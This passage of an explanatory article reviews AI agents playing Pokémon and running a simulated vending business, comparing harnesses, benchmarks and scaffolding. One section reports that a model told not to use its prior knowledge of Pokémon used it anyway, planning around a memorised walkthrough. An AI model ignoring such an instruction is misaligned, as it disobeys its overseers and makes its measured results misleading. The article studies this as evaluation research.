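Opus 4.6 was then stuck in Victory Road for months. The player has to push boulders onto floor switches there, and the model usually failed to recognize the switches. One viewer recalls that it once wrote down what a switch looked like, which helped with the next puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory files.

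Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026. It could see the switches, and it quickly abandoned approaches that weren't working, though it sometimes gave up on puzzles it could have solved. Changes to its harness let it zoom in on the screen, save screenshots for later and press more buttons per step, so its step counts aren't comparable with earlier ones. But the developer had by then removed a second copy of Claude that used to check the first one's work. The final obstacle was mainly visual, so finishing the game is weaker evidence of better tracking than Opus 4.6's faster progress was.

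After Gemini 2.5 Pro's first win, Gemini finished Pokémon games with simpler harnesses that gave it less and less help. By early 2026, it had completed Pokémon Blue without the map or the specialized helpers for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles, although it could still write its own route-finding programs.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game. The company did not publish how many steps or attempts this took.

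### Separating the model from its harness

These runs used different games, harnesses and ways of counting steps. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody could tell whether Gemini 3 Pro's 173-hour completion was better than Claude Opus 4.6's run to Victory Road. The paper introduces a standard test based on the opening of Pokémon Emerald, with 15 milestones ending at the first gym leader, an opponent the player must beat to progress. An average player finishes it in 82 minutes.

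Frontier models without a harness completed effectively none of the game. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. General coding harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex did better but could not stay coherent over thousands of decisions, and agents in them often misjudged how far they had progressed. The same models succeeded in a harness built for the game, which had a route planner, separate agents for battles and puzzles, and a check on whether each objective was complete.

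The harness therefore determined whether the agents succeeded, but the model still affected how long they took. In the purpose-built harness, Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 6 to 21 hours. The game kept running while the agents reasoned, so some of this gap is due to speed rather than coherence.

A few months later, Fable 5 finished a whole game from screenshots. This is consistent with the earlier result because Fable 5 had a minimal harness rather than none. A full playthrough doesn't fit in a context window, so the model must have had some way to carry information forward.

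### A familiar game and an unfamiliar one

In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu describes a hobbyist's attempt to check Anthropic's result. Each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with the model's summary. Fable 5 beat the first gym leader after 1,785 turns. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much more help and took about 35,000 actions to get near the third gym leader.

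The model was instructed not to use its prior knowledge of Pokémon, but it did. It wrote down which city to visit and which item to collect there 141 turns before the game mentioned the item. A walkthrough learned in training can partly replace a situation model, since it supplies the next goal and the relevant places even when the agent hasn't kept track of them.

To remove this advantage, Hu, in *The Brave Wanderer*, ran the same model and harness on a fan-made variant of FireRed, released in January 2026, with a new story. Both runs lasted 2,000 turns:

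| Measure | FireRed | Unfamiliar variant |
|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations on record | 6 | 34 |
| Tokens the model wrote | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

The model updated its notes about as often in both games, but it kept getting lost in the unfamiliar one. At turn 456, it stood in front of a building that it described as looking like a Pokémon Center, and walked past. At turn 1,570, it received a quest to meet a chef at the Pokémon Center on that island. Nearly 400 turns later, it was still guessing in its notes where the building was. The harness had long since discarded the screenshot, and the notes did not include the location, which became clearly important only when the model received the quest.

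Spatial errors were rare in the earlier Pokémon and vending-machine traces, but they became Fable 5's main difficulty when it had no map or memorized walkthrough.

The comparison has only one run per game, and the variant's first maze is harder than FireRed's opening, as Hu acknowledges. Recall also can't fully explain progress across models, since older Claude models were trained on the walkthroughs too. But a win in a famous game probably overstates how well a model would stay oriented in an unfamiliar setting.

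### A year of selling snacks

Vending-Bench 2 extends the original vending-machine simulation to a full year. According to Epoch AI, the main changes are that suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries may arrive late or never, and customers demand refunds. Late deliveries test coherence severely, since most failures in the original began when an agent assumed that goods had already arrived.

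The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, and according to Epoch AI even the top models earn a small fraction of that.

A low balance can come from poor strategy or lost coherence, and the score doesn't show which. The ideal strategy's $63,000 a year is about $173 a day. An agent that never lost track of anything but made a tenth of that each day would earn about $6,300 over the year, almost the same as one that followed the ideal strategy for 36 days and then stopped trading.

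Some evidence suggests that strategy explains much of the gap. In the original simulation, the one human player kept selling to the end but finished with less than half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average balance, so staying coherent is not enough to run the business well. The original study also reported how far into each run sales stopped, which is a better measure of coherence than the balance. Researchers could start to separate the effects of strategy and coherence if they had that figure for each new model, along with the number of times it acted on a false belief about its stock.

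### Whether scaffolding will last

Scaffolding is the help a harness provides beyond running the loop, such as maps, checkers and state records. *Research Notes*, an account of running three models on Pokémon Red, describes it as compensating for missing abilities such as long-term context. If so, scaffolding should become unnecessary as models acquire those abilities.

Anthropic argues that developers should keep testing whether each part of a harness is still needed. Its example, as Hu recounts it, compares how two models used memory files in Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon, and was stuck in the second town. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three gym badges and ten files in organized folders, including one of lessons from its failures. Fable 5 also coped with less guidance. In Hu's *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon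 Sapphire Vision-Only*, the instructions no longer included advice on taking notes or on how many buttons to press, yet the model played faster than it had in FireRed, though it also knew Sapphire well.

Training could teach models to do more of this work themselves. Reasoning models already resisted self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment. The small model that Zhu and colleagues trained needed far fewer context resets after training, but it learned mainly by imitating a stronger model, so the improvement may not have come from practice at managing context.

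The opposing view is that people will give better models longer tasks, and the same failures will appear later in the episode. Fable 5 had trouble in the unfamiliar game, and newer models still do worse as LOCA-bench environments get larger, which supports this view. Even a perfect model would have to look up again whatever its summaries and notes left out.

A shrinking benefit from scaffolding on a fixed test is compatible with both views. Suppose a state record doubles a model's time horizon from 10 hours to 20, and for a later model it doubles the horizon from 100 hours to 200. If the risk per hour is constant, the success rates are:

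| Task length | Earlier model, no record | Earlier model, record | Later model, no record | Later model, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50% | 71% | 93% | 97% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 3% | 50% | 71% |

On 10-hour tasks, the record's benefit falls from 21 points for the earlier model to about 3 for the later one, which makes it look almost obsolete at that length. On 100-hour tasks, the later model still gains 21 points from it.

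Researchers should therefore test each model at the task length where it fails half the time without the record. If the record's benefit still shrinks from one model to the next, newer models are doing more of what the record did. If the benefit stays the same, the problem has only moved to longer tasks. The tasks should be unfamiliar to the models, and the added length should include real changes in the environment.

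Hu plans to test models on the official Pokémon FireRed with its map secretly rearranged, which would help control for models' familiarity with the game. The geography a model had memorized would then be out of date. A model that tracks its surroundings should start to rely on the screen over the memorized walkthrough after a few wrong turns.
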